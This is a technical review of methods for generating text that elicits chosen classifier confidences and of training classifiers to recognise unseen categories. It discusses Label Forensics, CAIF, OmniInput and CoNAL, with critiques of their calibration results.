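Booth and colleagues' sampler searched CLEVR scenes, where an object's shape and colour are discrete and the rendering software provides no gradients. It still found scenes with cones that the classifier misclassified with high confidence. For discrete attributes, the sampler drew a new value from a list of options, with the current value as the most likely draw. This result counts against the common explanation that these methods are hard to carry over from images to text because pixels are continuous and words are discrete.

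Changing one object can affect the classifier as abruptly as changing one word. In one scene of cubes and cylinders, the classifier was 97.1% confident that there was exactly one sphere. When Booth and colleagues removed a small red cylinder, the classifier's confidence fell to 0.1%.

A similar approach for text is to hide one word, have a masked language model such as BERT propose a replacement that fits the context, and accept or reject it using the Metropolis–Hastings rule. Du and colleagues acknowledge that this may work well without gradients, but they use gradients because left-to-right models such as GPT-2 have no equally obvious way to generate proposals.

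The CLEVR example is inconclusive because objects also have continuous positions, which the sampler can adjust a little at a time. The sampler succeeded with targets near 1 but found no CLEVR scenes that divided the classifier's confidence evenly. Booth and colleagues suspect that the classifier, which was only about 60% accurate, is overconfident and rarely gives such answers, but abrupt changes between discrete options could produce the same failure. A cleaner test would place the objects on a grid and use a classifier trained to give ambiguous answers, as Booth and colleagues did for digits. CLEVR shows that a sampler can find confident errors even when some attributes are discrete, but it leaves open whether one can reach a target of 0.5.

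Unlike most text, each CLEVR scene also has a compact description, a short list of objects with their shapes, colours and positions. Any sensible list produces a realistic picture, changing one entry does not affect the others, and the list gives the true answer. For digits and clothing, five numbers were enough to produce an image, but they did not include its true category. The embeddings of a 20-token text contain about 20,000 numbers, and almost every setting of them corresponds to no text.

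Restaurant descriptions are an exception because the published samples mostly vary in a few details, such as the name, food, price, rating and location. A tester could choose those details at random, turn them into sentences with a template, and know the food type without asking a judge. This regularity may be one reason the samplers did so well on them. Customer complaints and news stories have no such standard list of details.

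A useful description must be short, but slight changes to it must also give similar texts, with similar confidence from the classifier. A language model that writes from left to right can use one random number to choose each token, so 20 numbers determine a text of 20 tokens, and nearly any 20 will give a fairly fluent one. But a slight change to the first number can change the first word and, through it, every word that follows, so the classifier's confidence could change unpredictably. Prompts and sentence embeddings are two candidates for a description that meets both requirements.

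The lack of such a description is probably a larger obstacle to finding confident errors on unseen categories than the discreteness of words, because without one the sampler has trouble keeping texts realistic and their true category fixed. Discreteness is still a problem when the target is a specific confidence such as 0.5. Even a perfect description must be turned into actual words, and there may be no realistic text nearby to which the model assigns that confidence.

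## Producing text for a chosen classifier output

A language model can write fluent text on request, without a search through words. *Fill In The Gaps* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2024) prompts one for texts that a classifier should label with a stated probability. Other methods perturb a sentence's embedding, reweight each next word, or sample across all the outputs a classifier can give. Some set the classifier's confidence, while others set only its label.

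### Asking for a probability

Ba and colleagues wanted to improve the calibration of small classifiers rather than test them. They fine-tuned BERT on six two-category tasks, such as telling complaints from other tweets. They then sorted validation texts into 10, 15 or 20 bins by the probability BERT gave to one of the categories. (These bins run from 0 to 1, whereas confidence with two categories starts at 0.5.) A bin counted as poorly calibrated if its average probability differed by more than 0.03 from the share of its texts that belonged to that category.

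Texts from these bins served as patterns for new ones. The prompt gave Llama 2, in its seven-billion-parameter chat version, a definition of both categories and three examples of each. It then presented one text with the average probability of its bin, told Llama 2 to act as the classifier, and requested three similar texts with a different probability. The requested figure was the bin's average moved towards the share observed in that bin, but never across 50%. (The paper's table of rules has the probability rising in bins that are high and overconfident, but its code lowers it.)

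In one real review, a customer complained that a camera's zoom was too loud to use in quiet places. The review came from a bin where the classifier was overconfident, with an average probability of 75% for "negative", so the prompt specified texts that were 55% negative and 45% positive. Llama 2 wrote a review that praised a router but called its price a bit steep.

Llama 2 then labelled the new texts to make sure that they belonged to the same category as the original. Retraining used only the text and this label, without the 55%, so BERT learned to classify the router review as simply negative. Training on that label pushes BERT to be more certain about a mixed review, which works against the aim of reducing overconfidence. Kong and colleagues, by contrast, kept the mixture in the label when they interpolated between topics.

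The labels can also be wrong. In the task of classifying writing about films as objective or subjective, one generated sentence describes a story as remarkable and a testament to hope and determination. The training data labels it objective, although the definition in the prompt lists evaluative language as a sign of subjective text.

The method specifies a target confidence for each new text but doesn't ensure that BERT's output matches it. Ba and colleagues do not report what probability BERT gave to the new texts, so the router review may have scored 55% or 95%. Running BERT once on each text would have provided these probabilities.

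A language model asked for text that gets a chosen confidence from a classifier may also interpret the request as one for a chosen intensity. *Evaluating the Smooth Control of Attribute Intensity in Text Generation with LLMs* (2024) tests requests for intensity, with phrases such as "a little bit angry", and also edits a model's internal representations by an adjustable amount. Intensity and confidence can differ, since a classifier may be certain that a mildly irritated message is angry.

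### Effect on ECE and accuracy

The abstract claims an average of up to 34% higher accuracy and 33% lower ECE, but these figures come from different tasks and settings. The accuracy gain is for bank queries, where ECE hardly changed, and the ECE reduction is for product reviews, where accuracy rose by two points.

For a fairer comparison, the table uses the same setting for all six tasks, with 20 bins and the new texts added to the real ones. All figures are percentages averaged over three runs.

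| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after | ECE with temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints in tweets | 86.7 | 89.0 | 5.8 | 4.6 | 4.9 |
| Objective or subjective film text | 95.5 | 95.9 | 3.4 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Two kinds of bank query | 70.8 | 95.0 | 23.4 | 22.4 | 25.3 |
| Product reviews | 88.4 | 89.6 | 6.0 | 4.9 | 3.8 |
| Titles of scientific papers | 80.5 | 82.0 | 10.5 | 7.5 | 7.0 |
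| Influenza or anaphylaxis | 86.4 | 86.7 | 5.1 | 4.6 | 5.6 |

Both measures improved on every task. Compared with temperature scaling, the new texts gave a lower ECE on three tasks, the same ECE on one and a higher ECE on two. Temperature scaling takes almost no computation but cannot raise accuracy. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) covers language models that classify from examples in the prompt. Like temperature scaling, its method transforms the predicted probabilities instead of writing new texts.

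The bank queries explain the large gain in accuracy. That task had 177 training texts, of which a fifth went into the validation set. Five passes over the remaining 142, in batches of 32, give about 25 small updates, so the original BERT had barely learned the task. According to the paper, the retrained BERT also learned from the validation texts, so it had more real data and more updates as well as the synthetic texts. It is right 95% of the time, so overconfidence can account for at most five points of its remaining ECE of 22.4%, and the rest must be underconfidence. Isotonic regression, which remaps the probabilities with a rising step function, reached an ECE of 6.3% on the same task, with an accuracy of 85.0%.

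The experiments include no control in which Llama 2 writes the same number of texts without a requested probability, so the improvements could come from the extra text alone. The choice of bins was also noisy. The validation set for product reviews had about 600 texts, or 30 per bin if they were spread evenly over 20 bins. The observed share in a middle bin would then have a standard error of about 0.09, three times the threshold for calling the bin poorly calibrated. *AutoGeTS* (Xue, Jin and colleagues, 2025) instead chooses examples through an automated search for those that lead a language model to write the most useful training texts.

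Ba and colleagues support their method with a bound on calibration error:

$$\epsilon_{\text{ECE}} = \epsilon_a + \bigl|\text{Conf}(X) - \text{Conf}(X^*)\bigr|$$

Here $\epsilon_a$ limits the difference between accuracy on the training data and expected accuracy, and shrinks as the training set grows. The last term is the difference between expected and observed confidence. The bound $\epsilon_{\text{ECE}}$ limits only the difference between ECE on the training data and its expected value, so a classifier for which both are 20% would satisfy even the tightest bound.

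The published method does not allow for unseen categories, because its labelling step assigns every text to one of the two known categories. A tester could drop that step and ask for texts on a third subject.

### Label Forensics and the radius of a label

In *Label Forensics*, Du, Yang and colleagues (2025) aim to recover the meaning of each of a classifier's labels by finding many sentences that receive it. The classifier returns only labels, with no probabilities and no explanation of what the labels mean.

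A language model first writes sentences around words from WordNet, a large dictionary organized by meaning, and the classifier sorts them. The method then varies each sentence $s$ by encoding it into embeddings, adding Gaussian noise $\delta$ with standard deviation $\alpha$, and decoding the result back into a sentence. The encoder and decoder come from T5, a language model given extra training here to paraphrase without instructions. Because the decoder writes a whole sentence, the method largely avoids the rounding problem of the gradient-based samplers.

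The radius of a sentence is the largest amount of noise at which the label usually survives:

$$\alpha(s, \eta) = \sup\bigl\{\alpha : \mathbb{P}\bigl[\mathcal{M}(\text{Dec}(\text{Enc}(s) + \delta)) = \mathcal{M}(s)\bigr] \ge \eta\bigr\}$$

$\mathcal{M}$ is the classifier and $\eta$ is, for example, 0.7. A binary search finds the radius. It tries the midpoint of a range of noise levels, decodes a batch of perturbed sentences and counts how many keep the label. If at least 70% do, the search moves to the upper half of the range, and otherwise to the lower half. It stops when the range is narrower than 0.001.

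In Label Forensics, $\eta$ is a share of sentences, although the paper calls it a confidence threshold. The method controls the label but not the classifier's confidence, because a classifier would keep the label "spam" on every paraphrase whether it gave each one a probability of 0.51 or 0.99.

Using the share of sentences that keep their label makes the search easier, because in a large batch this share changes gradually with the noise, while the classifier's confidence on a single sentence jumps when a word changes. If the classifier returned probabilities, the same search could find a noise level at which average confidence is 0.7, although confidence on individual sentences might still be far from 0.7.

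The final selection favours sentences that have a large radius, are typical of their own label and are unlike those of other labels. Du, Yang and colleagues then drew 100 sentences from the resulting regions for each label of five classifiers. The classifiers gave the intended label to 92.24% of these sentences on average, from 86.6% for a five-level sentiment classifier to 96.0% for a spam filter. The published samples are fluent, and automatic scores suggest that the paraphrases stay close in meaning to the originals.

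High agreement is easier to reach for a label that the classifier gives to almost anything. In a detector of attempts to bypass a chatbot's safety rules, all 100 sentences for "clean prompt" kept their label, compared with 84 for the harmful label. If heavy noise produces nonsense and the classifier calls nonsense clean, "clean" can have a very large radius that reveals little about what the label means.

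This weakness is useful for finding unseen categories. The sentences start from general vocabulary, so many probably fall outside the classifier's categories, yet each receives a label. For legitimate messages in the spam filter, the method recovers meanings such as "brightness" and "cleanliness", which have little to do with email. A tester could instead choose the starting sentences, for example from chess reports for a classifier trained only on football and tennis. The radius would then measure how robust the mistaken label is to paraphrase, and the paraphrases would probably still be about chess.

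### Classifier-guided decoding

Guided decoding adjusts a language model's choices as it writes. Sitdikov, Balagansky and colleagues (2022), in *Classifiers are Better Experts for Controllable Text Generation*, call their version CAIF. For each possible next token $x_i$, it multiplies the language model's probability by a power of the classifier's probability for the wanted category $c$:

$$p(x_i \mid x_{<i}, c) \;\propto\; p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\; p(c \mid x_{\le i})^{\alpha}$$

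Suppose the language model gives one word a probability of 0.3 and another 0.1, and the classifier gives the resulting texts 0.2 and 0.8. Between these two words, the second is chosen 57% of the time with $\alpha = 1$ and 99.7% of the time with $\alpha = 5$. The exponent sets how strongly the classifier influences the choice, but it doesn't set a target confidence for the finished text.

Running the classifier on every token in the vocabulary would be too slow, so CAIF scores only the 100 that the language model finds most likely. It then reweights these tokens and chooses from the best 20. CAIF needs the classifier's probabilities but no gradients, and the classifier doesn't have to share the language model's vocabulary, so an existing BERT classifier can be used.

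To avoid a category, Sitdikov and colleagues make $\alpha$ negative. This works better than using $(1 - p)^{\alpha}$ with a positive $\alpha$ because it keeps pushing the category's probability towards zero even when the text is already harmless, which is also why the formula never settles at a chosen value. With $\alpha = -5$, lowering the probability of toxicity from 0.01 to 0.001 multiplies a token's weight by 100,000. With $(1 - p)^5$, the same reduction raises the weight by less than 5%.

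In a test on 10,000 harmless openings, with 25 continuations of each, ordinary GPT-2 wrote at least one toxic continuation for 43.1% of the openings, and CAIF for 3.3%. A different classifier from the one that guided the writing judged toxicity. CAIF's perplexity was 15.0, against 25.5 for ordinary GPT-2, but this doesn't show that guidance improves fluency, because CAIF chose among only 20 tokens at each step while ordinary GPT-2 chose from a wider set. The same restriction lowered the perplexity of DExperts, a rival method, from 32.4 to 20.2.

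The examples are grammatical but not always sensible. Given the opening "Her death was first", CAIF with $\alpha = -10$ continued with "celebrated widely" and praise for the woman's achievements. With $\alpha = -5$, one continuation had a coroner confirm that she survived. The guidance changed what the text was about, so CAIF, like the samplers, could turn a chess report into a football report.

CAIF also applies its classifier to unfinished sentences. *Toward Beginner-Friendly LLMs for Language Learning* (2025) explains that an ordinary classifier, unlike the specially trained predictor in FUDGE, has not learned to judge these sentences by how they will end. *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) instead reweights tokens by the expected probability of the property over all possible continuations, and *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) also accounts for possible continuations.

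Expected probability is the wrong quantity to steer by when the target is a value such as 0.5. If half the likely endings give a probability of 0 and half give 1, the expected value is exactly 0.5, but none of those endings gives a probability near 0.5. The formula in *TRACE Back from the Future* accepts any score between 0 and 1 for the finished text, so a tester could replace the probability with the weight that Bayes-TrEx uses to favor inputs near the target. The expected weight would be almost zero in this example, which would steer the text elsewhere. It could be hard to estimate accurately, because only a few of the possible endings contribute when the tolerance is strict.

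### OmniInput

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OMNIINPUT*, sample inputs at every level of a model's output instead of aiming at one. With the Wang–Landau sampler already used on digit images, they estimate how many inputs produce each output:

$$\rho(z) = \sum_{x \in \Omega} \delta(z - f(x))$$

$\Omega$ contains all possible inputs, each counted once, $f(x)$ is the model's score, and the delta function selects the inputs whose score is $z$. People then rate samples from each narrow band of scores. For a classifier, a rating runs from 0, if the input doesn't belong to the predicted category, to 1, if it clearly does. With $r(z)$ for the average rating, the share of correct answers among all inputs that score at least $\lambda$ is

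$$\text{precision}_\lambda = \frac{\sum_{z \ge \lambda} r(z)\, \rho(z)}{\sum_{z \ge \lambda} \rho(z)}$$

The most common scores dominate this average. If 1,000 times as many inputs score 4 as score 7, the precision for scores of 4 and above depends almost entirely on the inputs that score 4.

Across its versions, OmniInput covers image classifiers, one text classifier and several language models. The text classifier is DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, fine-tuned to classify film reviews as positive or negative, which it does with 91% accuracy. The sampler searched sequences of 66 tokens, the longest length in the dataset, and sequences of 10 tokens, a typical length.

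At a score of 7 (a probability of about 99.9% if the score is the log-odds), the texts sampled by OmniInput are strings of unrelated words. One starts "positive dazzling textual quilt shale funk". The 10-token samples are no more readable, and usually include a word or two of praise such as "vibrant" or "inspiring". The samples are evidence that DistilBERT relies on positive keywords, but a user would not send texts like these.

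The samples are unreadable because every sequence is counted once. Two of the 10 tokens mark the start and end. With a vocabulary of about 30,000, the other eight allow about $10^{36}$ sequences, very few of which are sentences. Almost all of these sequences lie outside the known categories, but they don't belong to any other recognizable category either.

The experiments with GPT-2 and Llama also used text, but they measured how predictable it was to the model, not the model's confidence in a category. The score is the average negative log-probability per token, which is lower for more predictable text. For GPT-2, 25-token texts scoring around 3.5 are often readable and those around 5.5 much less so, but the most predictable are repetitions such as "grocery stores, grocery stores". Filtering the classifier's samples for high probability would therefore not remove all the nonsense.

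### What each method controls

| Method | Output it controls | Access to the classifier | Readability | Use with an unseen category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ba and colleagues | Requests a probability, without a check | Probabilities, no gradients | Fluent short texts | Possible with a new prompt and without the labelling step |
| Label Forensics | Label only | Labels, no gradients | Fluent paraphrases | Possible by choosing the starting sentences |
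| CAIF | Pushes a probability up or down | Probabilities, no gradients | Fluent, sometimes absurd | Weak, because guidance can change the subject |
| OmniInput | Covers a range of scores and estimates their frequency | Scores and gradients | Mostly unreadable for the text classifier | None, because it doesn't fix the subject |

Only OmniInput generates text for a chosen classifier output, but its texts are the least readable. The methods that produce fluent text have no rule for rejecting a text when the classifier's confidence is off target. Adding one is easy if the classifier returns probabilities, since a tester can generate many texts and keep those whose confidence is close to the target.

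### A test for text from unseen categories

A search of arXiv found no language version of the unseen-category test by Booth and colleagues. Such a test would have to produce readable text from a chosen unseen category, to which the classifier assigns a set confidence, and estimate how often that confidence occurs.

A bank's classifier might be trained on questions about lost cards, transfers and loans, but not exchange rates. A language model with no information about the classifier writes 10,000 customer questions about exchange rates. The tester runs the classifier on all of them and sorts them by confidence. If 200 have a confidence of at least 0.95, the frequency of such high confidence is 2%, with a standard error of 0.14 percentage points if the questions are independent. Every prediction is wrong, so the average confidence over all 10,000 equals the calibration error on this category.

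This method is the text equivalent of sampling images of bags at random from an image generator, and it also tends to miss rare errors. If one question in a million reaches the target confidence, a random sample of 10,000 questions has a 99% chance of containing none.

Guided decoding could find the rare cases, and a correction could recover their frequency. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the language model writes question $x$ without guidance, and $q(x)$ the probability with it. From $N$ guided questions, the estimated frequency of a confidence band $B$ is

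$$\hat{F}(B) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, \mathbf{1}\bigl[\text{conf}(x_i) \in B\bigr]$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the confidence lies in the band and 0 otherwise. The formula requires that guidance be able to produce every question in the band that the language model could have written. CAIF doesn't meet this requirement because it limits the choice of next token to 20 candidates. The ratios can also vary enormously. If guidance doubles the probability of each token in a 20-token question, that question gets a weight of about one in a million, and a few questions with larger weights may dominate the estimate.

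The other route is to have OmniInput weight each text by its probability under a language model that writes about exchange rates, instead of counting each text once. Readable questions would then make up most of the weighted total. The sampler would still have to move between them by replacing one word at a time, with all the difficulties that involves.

People would have to check the category of the questions in each confidence band, not just in a random sample of all the questions. Suppose 1% of the generated questions are really about transfers and the classifier labels them correctly with high confidence, while another 0.1% are true exchange-rate questions that it mislabels with high confidence. About ten in eleven of the apparent high-confidence errors would then be correct answers, even though 99% of the generated questions were about exchange rates.

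## CoNAL: examples of new categories written by a language model

The exchange-rate questions in the bank example tested a finished classifier. A language model can also write such texts for training, as artificial outliers on which the classifier learns to be less confident. Unlike the perturbed embeddings of Kong and colleagues, these outliers are readable, so a person can check which category they belong to. *Contrastive Novelty-Augmented Learning* (Xu, Ren and Jia, 2022) introduces such a method, CoNAL, in which a language model also proposes the new categories.

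### Real text as outliers

In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) kept the uniform-prediction loss of Lee and colleagues but replaced the generated outlier images with a large, varied collection of real images or text. For text, they trained small networks to classify newsgroup posts, questions or film reviews, then fine-tuned them with Wikipedia sentences as outliers. The test outliers came from other datasets, such as restaurant reviews and image captions. Average AUROC rose from 82.7% to 97.7% for newsgroup posts, from 82.1% to 99.3% for questions and from 61.6% to 89.3% for film reviews.

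For images, training on real outliers worked much better than training on generated ones. A CIFAR-10 classifier had an average AUROC of 88.1% after ordinary training, 89.6% after training with the GAN of Lee and colleagues, and 97.2% after further training on real outliers.

The gains were much less reliable when the test images differed from the known ones mainly in category. A classifier of 365 kinds of scene improved only from 61.5% to 63.1% on 69 other kinds of scene. A classifier of 100 kinds of object improved only from 75.4% to 75.7% on the ten kinds in CIFAR-10, although a classifier of those ten kinds improved from 87.9% to 93.3% on the 100.

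For text, the difficulty is probably that a Wikipedia sentence differs from a newsgroup post in style as well as subject. A classifier can lower the loss by learning to recognize the style, which doesn't help it detect a newsgroup post on an unseen subject. Hendrycks and colleagues found that the outlier text had to resemble the training text fairly closely, because otherwise the network could rely on easy cues.

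*kFolden* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) gets outliers in the right style from the training data itself. For K known categories, it trains K classifiers, each of which treats a different category as unseen. Each classifier learns to classify texts from the other K − 1 categories and to divide its probability evenly among them when it receives a text from its missing category. At test time, the method averages the K sets of probabilities, using zero for each classifier's missing category.

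With four known categories, one of the four classifiers always assigns zero confidence to the correct category, so the average cannot exceed 0.75 even on the easiest input. With two known categories, each classifier has only one category left, so the average is always an even split. The averaged confidence may still rank inputs well, but it needs rescaling before it can be read as a probability.

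### Naming categories and writing examples

CoNAL uses two prompts, the first to generate category names. AG News, one of the test datasets, has stories about world affairs, sports, business, and science and technology. If the experimenters hold out business, they give the large language model GPT-3 the instruction "Generate a diverse list of news genres" with the three remaining names, and GPT-3 continues the list with names such as "weather" and "relationships".

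Xu and colleagues merge the names from five such requests, since the names in a single reply tended to come from one narrow group. They use an online thesaurus to remove synonyms of the known names, such as "happiness" when "joy" is known. They also delete the name of the held-out category, in case GPT-3's training data included the dataset.

The second prompt goes to GPT-J, a smaller language model with six billion parameters. The prompt contains one labelled example from each known category, followed by one of the new category names, and GPT-J writes a text to match that name. The method repeats this until it has 100,000 texts.

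The generated texts must be plausible and belong to a new category. A plausible outlier shares the length, format and tone of the training data, so the classifier can't recognize it by style and has to use its content. A plausible text from a known category would train the classifier to be less confident in a correct answer. Wikipedia sentences would not pass as news stories, and a blend of two training texts does not belong to a new category.

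### The two losses

Outlier Exposure penalizes an outlier by the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the classifier's probabilities. This differs from the KL penalty of Lee and colleagues only by a constant, so it is also smallest at an even split. CoNAL's contrastive loss instead compares the confidence $c$ on an outlier $x'$ with the confidence on a known example $x$, with $\lambda$ as the weight of the penalty:

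$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CCL}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{known}}\bigl[-\log p(y \mid x)\bigr] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{known, outlier}}\bigl[\max(0,\; c(x') - c(x))\bigr]$$

Suppose a classifier with four categories has confidence 0.90 on a known example and 0.70 on an outlier, with the remaining 0.30 spread evenly over the other three categories. Outlier Exposure gives the outlier a penalty of 1.82, which is 0.43 above the minimum of ln 4, so training keeps lowering the confidence on the outlier towards 0.25. The contrastive penalty is zero because 0.70 is below 0.90.

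If the known example had confidence 0.60, the contrastive penalty would be 0.10. Training could reduce it by lowering confidence on the outlier or raising confidence on the known example. The Outlier Exposure penalty would still be 1.82, since it doesn't depend on the known example. At each training step, CoNAL takes 40 known examples and 40 outliers and averages the contrastive penalty over all 1,600 pairs.

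### Results on held-out categories

Xu and colleagues built 14 tests from four datasets by removing one or more categories from training and adding them to the test set. Apart from AG News, the datasets were Emotion (tweets sorted by emotion), TREC-10 (questions sorted by the type of answer) and TACRED (sentences sorted by the relation between two people, places or organizations). The main tests used BERT-base as the classifier.

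The main measure is the area under the accuracy-coverage curve, or AUAC. The curve shows accuracy on the answered inputs as the confidence threshold falls and coverage rises to 100%. Any answer to an input from an unseen category counts as wrong. In the earlier test, where the classifier got 72 of 100 inputs right, AUAC would be about 72% if confidence were unrelated to accuracy and about 96% if every right answer had higher confidence than every wrong one.

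The table gives averages over the four datasets, with accuracy on known TREC-10 questions in the last column. All figures are percentages.

| Training | AUAC | AUROC | TREC-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.3 | 71.1 | 96.6 |
| kFolden | 88.7 | 73.9 | 96.5 |
| Outlier Exposure, Wikipedia text | 90.7 | 74.6 | 96.6 |
| Outlier Exposure, CoNAL's generated texts | 89.5 | 76.0 | 71.3 |
| Contrastive loss, generated texts without new category names | 91.8 | 77.9 | 96.3 |
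| CoNAL | 92.3 | 79.4 | 96.4 |
| Contrastive loss, texts generated from the true category name | 92.7 | 80.6 | 96.5 |
| Contrastive loss, real examples of the unseen categories | 94.8 | 88.0 | 96.0 |
| Outlier Exposure, real examples of the unseen categories | 95.7 | 96.7 | 96.4 |

CoNAL improved both averages with almost no loss of accuracy on known categories, but inventing category names contributed little of the gain. When GPT-J's prompt contained only known examples and an instruction such as "Generate a news headline", with no category names, training with the contrastive loss still achieved 2.5 of the 3.0 points gained in AUAC and 6.8 of the 8.3 in AUROC.

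Using a larger classifier helped about as much as CoNAL did. RoBERTa-large with ordinary training had an AUAC 2.8 points higher than BERT-base. CoNAL improved the larger models too, but by less.

Xu and colleagues tried lowering confidence indiscriminately with label smoothing, which trains the classifier to give the correct category slightly less than full probability on every training example. Average AUAC fell from 89.3% to 85.8% and AUROC from 71.1% to 67.4%. A similar penalty had done well in tests by Kong and colleagues, but their score, unlike AUAC and AUROC, can improve even when the ranking of inputs by confidence does not.

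TACRED was much harder than the other datasets. BERT was trained on the six most frequent relations, and the other 35 were unseen. After ordinary training, AUROC was 46.3%, so unseen relations tended to get slightly higher confidence than known ones. Xu and colleagues suspect that BERT relies on the types of the two entities. If every training sentence about a person and a company concerns employment, for example, the classifier may confidently label a sentence about founding a company as employment too. CoNAL raised AUROC only to 50.9%, which is about chance. On the other three datasets, it raised the average AUROC from 79.3% to 88.9%.

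The held-out categories were also easy to guess. With "sadness" held out, GPT-3 proposed "despair" and "disappointment", and with science and technology held out, it proposed "technology". Deleting the exact name did not keep the category out of training. Xu and colleagues argue that predicting the unseen category is permissible and even desirable, which is reasonable because a developer would want the same help. But the tests are weak evidence about categories that a language model wouldn't propose. Xu and colleagues also checked for copied test data and found that the generated texts shared fewer word sequences with the test set than real held-out examples did.

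### Generated texts that belong to known categories

Xu and colleagues read 400 news stories generated to represent new categories and found that only 41% did, while 50.5% belonged to known categories. By contrast, 82% of the category names proposed for AG News were new. GPT-J often wrote stories that did not match the name it was given. For "technology", it wrote about Yahoo Japan buying a stake in Nikkei, which is business news, a known category in that test.

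Suppose a generated story is about sport, a known category, and the classifier labels it "sports" with confidence 0.95. Outlier Exposure would still train the classifier to spread its probability evenly across the known categories. Under the contrastive loss, the story gets no penalty when paired with a known story at 0.97 and a penalty of only 0.02 when paired with one at 0.93. In the second case, training lowers confidence on the generated story and raises it on the known one, so their average stays about the same. Generated stories that the classifier labels as confidently as its training data therefore do little harm.

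The errors did the most damage on TREC-10, where Outlier Exposure cut accuracy on known questions from 96.6% to 71.3%. The names were worse there, with 52% belonging to known categories, partly because the known categories were as broad as "entity". The training set also had only about 2,800 questions, compared with 100,000 generated ones. With batches of 40 over 5,000 steps, the classifier would see each real question about 70 times and each generated one about twice. It could memorize the real questions while learning from the generated ones to spread its probability evenly across the known categories for any other question. A new test question would then resemble the generated questions more than the memorized ones.

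Two further experiments support this explanation. On TREC-10, Outlier Exposure reduced accuracy once there were more than about 100 generated questions. On AG News, which is far larger, it reduced accuracy by only half a point with the full training set, but by as much as 35 points when Xu and colleagues cut that set to 30 stories. The contrastive loss reduced accuracy by less than 10 points at the smallest sizes and barely reduced it with 1,000 or more stories.

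Filtering can reduce errors in generated examples. In *CATFOOD*, Sachdeva, Tutek and Gurevych (2023) used language models to write questions and answers for training a smaller model to find answers in a passage. They removed questions that the passage didn't seem to answer, but restored some when at least two of three other models agreed with the generated answer. In a manual check of 50 examples per generator, fewer than 5% of those from the two best generators were wrong, compared with about 20% from an earlier method. However, checking an answer is easier than checking whether a category is new, because the passage contains the answer.

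### The gap to real examples

The last three rows of the table show that, on these datasets, the quality of the generated examples limited CoNAL more than the choice of category names did. Giving GPT-J the true name of the unseen category raised AUROC by only 1.2 points over CoNAL, from 79.4% to 80.6%. Replacing GPT-J's texts with real examples, while keeping the same loss, raised it by another 7.4 points, to 88.0%.

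Real examples also reversed the ranking of the two losses. Outlier Exposure reached an AUROC of 96.7% and the contrastive loss 88.0%, and on TACRED they reached 89.0% and 63.1%. Because the contrastive loss is lenient, bad outliers do less harm, but the model also learns less from good ones. GPT-J dates from 2021, and a newer model would probably keep to the requested category more often. Outlier Exposure might then be the better choice, at least with a large training set.

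On all four datasets, 1,000 generated texts were enough to improve AUAC, and CoNAL did better than ordinary training even with a generator of 125 million parameters.

### Ranking and calibration

AUAC, like AUROC, depends only on the order of the confidences. It measures whether right answers rank above wrong ones, although Xu and colleagues write that it captures calibration on known categories. Kong and colleagues' first imaginary model would have a contrastive penalty of zero because it ranked its inputs perfectly, even though it was more than 80 points overconfident on the unseen ones. Xu and colleagues' plots of individual inputs show that CoNAL lowered confidence more on unseen categories than on known ones, which is the right direction, but the plots don't measure the remaining gap between confidence and accuracy.

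Hendrycks and colleagues measured calibration for Outlier Exposure, though only on images. They mixed known images with outliers, counted every answer on an outlier as wrong, and computed the average gap between confidence and accuracy. This is ECE, except that each bin holds about 100 images instead of covering an equal range of confidence. They started with a classifier that used temperature scaling.

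| Known images | Number of categories | Temperature scaling | With Outlier Exposure | With Outlier Exposure and rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 10 | 10.9 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 12.6 | 5.6 | 4.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 11.3 | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 9.0 | 4.8 | 4.8 |

The improvement is also clear on the paper's main measure, the square root of the average squared gap. For CIFAR-10, this measure fell from 19.4 to 9.3.

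Rescaling removes the floor of 1/K on confidence:

$$c' = \frac{c - 1/K}{1 - 1/K}$$

With four categories, the correction changes a confidence of 0.25 to 0 and 0.70 to 0.60, and leaves 1 unchanged. The classifier can then report zero confidence in all of its categories. The correction helps most with few categories, because the minimum confidence is high, and makes almost no difference with 100 or 200. It also slightly lowers confidence on known inputs, from 0.90 to 0.87 with four categories.

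The share of outliers in this test is uncertain. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an even mixture of known images and outliers. With ten categories, outliers in that proportion would normally contribute at least 5 points to the average gap before rescaling, but the figure for house numbers is 2.4. One outlier in six, the share in their detection tests, would fit the results better. The comparison between methods still holds, but the absolute figures would be higher for an even mixture.

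Sachdeva and colleagues tested how training on generated text affects calibration on unfamiliar questions, rather than on unseen categories. They trained RoBERTa on one collection of questions and passages, with and without generated examples, and tested it on six other collections. Adding the generated examples raised the share of answers that exactly matched the correct one by up to 4.2 points on average, depending on the generator. A separate small model estimated from RoBERTa's confidence whether each answer was right. The generated examples made these estimates about 5% more accurate on average and reduced calibration error. The calibration result applies to confidence that a second model has corrected, and every question had a correct answer that RoBERTa could give.

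### Synthetic outliers from a larger model

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters to write the outliers. To get text from a different domain, such as mathematics problems, they asked the model for a few sample problems, then used those in a second prompt as patterns for more. To get text closer to the known data, they used a single prompt to show the model known examples and ask for something related, such as film reviews with the same sentiment as a set of news comments.

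In most of the tests, a version of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters learned to sort text into two known categories and a third, "neutral", for outliers. The known categories were either toxic and non-toxic news comments or unethical and safe exchanges with a chatbot. The table gives the percentage of unfamiliar texts that each detector accepted when set to accept 95% of known ones, so lower is better.

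| Known texts | Unfamiliar texts | Softmax confidence | Generated outliers | Real outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News comments | Mathematics problems | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| News comments | Film reviews | 92.3 | 10.2 | 0.1 |
| News comments | Statements about minority groups | 92.8 | 12.7 | 4.8 |
| Chatbot exchanges | Sexual content, drugs and weapons | 89.7 | 55.8 | 22.0 |
| Chatbot exchanges | Discrimination and hate speech | 93.4 | 66.4 | 50.6 |

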